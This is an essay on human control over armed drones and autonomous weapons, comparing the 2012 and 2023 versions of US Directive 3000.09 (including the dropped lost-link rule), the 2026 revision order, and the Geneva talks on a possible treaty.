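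Accounts of human control over a weapon's whole life also tend to leave out the supplier of its communications link. They cover designers, trainers and commanders, but in October 2026 someone outside the Ukrainian armed forces changed what thousands of weapons could do while they were in service. Horowitz and Scharre's definition of a weapon system, however, includes its communications links. Under that definition, a legal review of a satellite-guided drone should also establish who can slow or cut its connection, whether they must give warning, and what an armed drone does if that happens in flight.

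## Rules on lost links and human control: the US directive and the Geneva talks

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, set out which parts of an attack a weapon may carry out by itself. It included an explicit rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. The department dropped that rule when it rewrote the directive in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. By then, diplomats in Geneva had discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing on a treaty.

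### Judgment instead of control

Both versions of the directive require designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". American diplomats have explained that no single level suits every weapon, so a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles may require less judgment from its operator than a drone over a town.

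Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon left this phrase unchanged and that the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations. He led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. In their joint paper on meaningful human control, they accepted weapons that nobody can recall, provided the operator knew enough at launch.

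The word "judgment" suits that view because a commander can finish judging before the launch, whereas "control" suggests a power that lasts until impact. In War on the Rocks in 2025, Horowitz emphasised the human role in authorising force before anyone deploys the weapon. He also pointed out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

The directive covers armed drones, which Human Rights Watch (2023) classes as semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, even if software helps find and follow them. The directive exempts mines and munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided or wire-guided ones. A small drone that a pilot steers into a truck through a fibre-optic cable would presumably count as wire-guided. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, although the agency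 is active in drone warfare.

### The rule that disappeared

The 2012 rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. If communications failed or deteriorated, such a weapon was not to choose and attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

This sentence is missing from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre, who comments only on the changes he considers most significant, does not mention the deletion.

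Dropping the 2012 rule may have changed less than it seems to. A weapon that picks new targets after losing its link does not fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon would have to treat it as autonomous and send it to senior officials for approval. Breaking the rule in 2012 had the same consequence, because the directive required senior approval for weapons outside its permitted categories and did not ban them. But the old rule gave engineers a specific condition to test, which was what the weapon does when someone cuts the link. The remaining definition instead refers to the targets a weapon is "intended" to attack.

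| When the link fails | What a semi-autonomous weapon may do |
|---|---|
| Before an operator selects a target | Search, circle or fly home, but not attack |
| After selection, before the weapon fires | Attack the selected target, within the time and area the commander intended |
| During the final approach | Continue to the selected target |

The difficulty in the first situation is establishing whether anyone has selected a target. The 2023 directive defines selection as identifying a target "for engagement", so a camera operator who tells the software to follow a truck has not selected it for attack. The controls have to keep the two commands separate, because if one button did both, a weapon that lost its link could attack a truck the operator only meant to watch.

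Suppose a pilot has marked the truck for attack and the link fails before the drone fires. Either version allows the drone to go ahead, and the definition even allows software to choose when to fire. If the drone waits 20 minutes, a truck travelling at 60 km/h will be 20 km further on, perhaps in a crowded market. The 2023 version is stricter about this than the 2012 version, which limited only the time. A weapon must now complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or get further input from the operator. Without a link it cannot get that input, so it has to break off.

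Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. But the directive sets no figure for either, and a commander could intend a weapon to operate for an hour across a whole valley. The Reaper's designers were more cautious than the directive requires, since the aircraft cannot fire without a command.

A weapon that loses its link during the final approach may continue to its target. The directive explicitly classes terminal guidance as semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target, and it treats "fire and forget" missiles the same way. A Ukrainian-style drone that loses its link just after the pilot marks a truck a kilometre away could therefore fly on for 36 seconds with nobody able to stop it.

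### What the directive leaves open

In those 36 seconds, smoke might hide the truck and the software might lock onto another one. The drone would then attack a truck nobody had selected. The directive calls this an unintended engagement and requires designers to make such errors acceptably rare. It does not require the lowest possible risk, because that would mean never attacking.

An operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not "any tank of this model". Scharre considers this definition the most important clarification of 2023 because it marks the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The definition is less helpful if the formation splits up or an ambulance joins it after the link has failed.

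The 2012 rule covered "degraded" as well as lost communications, but did not define how poor a link had to be to count as degraded. This left unclear whether the rule would cover repeated dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds, like those Ukrainian pilots experienced. Neither version prescribes where the aircraft should go when contact is lost. Crews set that in the lost-link procedure. The 2023 text lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, but does not specify what a weapon should do when its position data may be wrong.

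The directive also adopts ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Switching off a weapon 300 km away requires either a data link or a mechanism that does so automatically.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

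Four categories can skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as some electronic attacks, against equipment.

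A drone that is semi-autonomous while its link works but hunts for targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it needs the review.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre observes that since 2023 any one of the reviewing officials can request a waiver, whereas before they had to request it together. The 2012 waiver clause expressly exempted the legal review from being waived. The new clause omits that exemption, although another paragraph still requires a legal review of every such weapon.

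The 2023 revision made human supervision more dependent on communications. Under the old text, a supervised defensive weapon had to be at the base or on the vehicle it protected, where people there could shut it down by hand. Scharre points out that the weapon may now be elsewhere on a network or on an unmanned ship. Its supervisor can then stop it only through a link.

Under the directive's definitions, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene even if the system fails, and "failure" includes degraded communications and jamming. A strict reading would require a weapon supervised from a distance to have a backup link or hold its fire when contact is lost. That would restore a lost-link rule for defensive weapons, but readers have to combine two glossary entries to find it, so it is much easier to overlook than the deleted sentence.

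### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. As far as is publicly known, the 2023 version was still the latest in early December.

The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the military's use of AI. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hasty revision might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have been through the existing reviews, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strict those reviews are.

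Other evidence suggested that the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would write parts of the directive into law. If it passed, a defense secretary could no longer remove those parts unilaterally.

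The memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. The order would not have helped the Ukrainian pilots whose satellite links slowed down four months later, because it protects only American forces and mentions AI systems but not communications. It would also prevent a company from cutting off an American unit that plainly misused its product.

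### From expert talks to the Review Conference

A group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2017. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. The limits on duration and area resemble those in the American directive, but none of the group's measures concerns the data link.

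The experts then began drafting elements of a possible agreement. Their 2025 working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the one that campaigners prefer. This compromise does not settle whether control must continue after launch.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions it wants include effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Intervening requires a working link if the weapon is distant. During the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

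The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, the 128 member states instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide only once it is drafted whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

| Participant | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms, no immediate treaty prohibitions |
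| Russia | Existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons; procedural objections |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding protocol |
| Switzerland, which presided | Defended the two-year mandate as a "significant step forward" |
| Red Cross | Binding rules; regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate |

European governments agree on more than the table shows. In 2022 seven of them, including France and Germany, proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other weapons with autonomous functions. The ban would be narrow, because a drone that a commander sends to search a valley stays within the chain of command even if nobody can reach it after takeoff.

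The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on its side during the conference. Its headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist described the same count as including states that are merely open to negotiating. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its members. That is not enough, because the convention works by consensus and one determined opponent can block a decision.

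Russia is right that existing law applies. An attacker who uses an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions. But the law does not specify how long a commander's choice of target remains valid after the link fails, and armed forces could set very different limits.

The American case for voluntary norms is better. States can adopt such norms quickly, and some that would never sign a treaty may follow them. A government can also impose fairly detailed rules on itself, as the United States did in Directive 3000.09. The weakness of voluntary rules is that a government can drop them without anyone else's consent, as the Pentagon did with the directive's clearest rule on lost communications. A treaty would make such a change harder, at least for the states that joined.

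Governments have agreed on rules for weapons that people no longer control. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also prohibits torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. Under a 1996 protocol to the convention now under discussion in Geneva, at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A similar clause could require an armed drone to become harmless within a set time after losing its link. Compliance would be easier to test than compliance with a requirement for "meaningful human control", though inspectors would still have to examine the software.

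States that do not want to wait could negotiate outside the convention, as they did over anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties.

### What the American and Chinese presidents agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

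Even if both governments honour Bessent's version, it requires little of them. A commander who sends a drone to search a valley is "involved", and so is an operator with six seconds to veto a missile. China's proposals in Geneva have been similarly narrow. In a 2018 paper, it described lethal autonomous weapons as having several features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. A drone that can be switched off remotely would fall outside that description, and the paper does not address what happens if an enemy jams the signal.

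### Why remotely piloted weapons stay outside

Most proposals, like the UN guidance quoted by Jurist, rely on the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. An ordinary Reaper does not meet that definition because its crew selects the targets.

There are good reasons for the exclusion. As Alston pointed out, the law of war already covers missiles fired from drones, so there is no obvious legal gap. The main disputes about drone strikes concern who may be attacked and in which countries, and a rule on human control would not resolve them. Dozens of states own such aircraft, and many would probably refuse to join a treaty that restricted drones, which would make agreement on autonomous weapons even less likely.

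Critics can reply that people with complete control over a drone have killed civilians by mistake. Such mistakes are a reason for better procedures and investigations, but they do not show that a treaty about machines choosing targets is the right place to require them.

A stronger objection is that software now influences the decisions of remote crews. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system, whatever delivers the explosive. A pilot who approves its suggestions within seconds meets the usual definition of human intervention but may have exercised very little judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing American definitions over replacing them. One such update would be to require that the pilot have enough time and information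 to reject a suggestion.

The exclusion also assumes that a weapon stays in one category, but a lost link can move it to another in flight. The drafters in Geneva could address this by borrowing from the Pentagon's review process, which covers any weapon with an autonomous mode. The agreement would then cover a drone that starts looking for targets when jammed, even if a pilot had steered it for the first hour, but not one that flies home.
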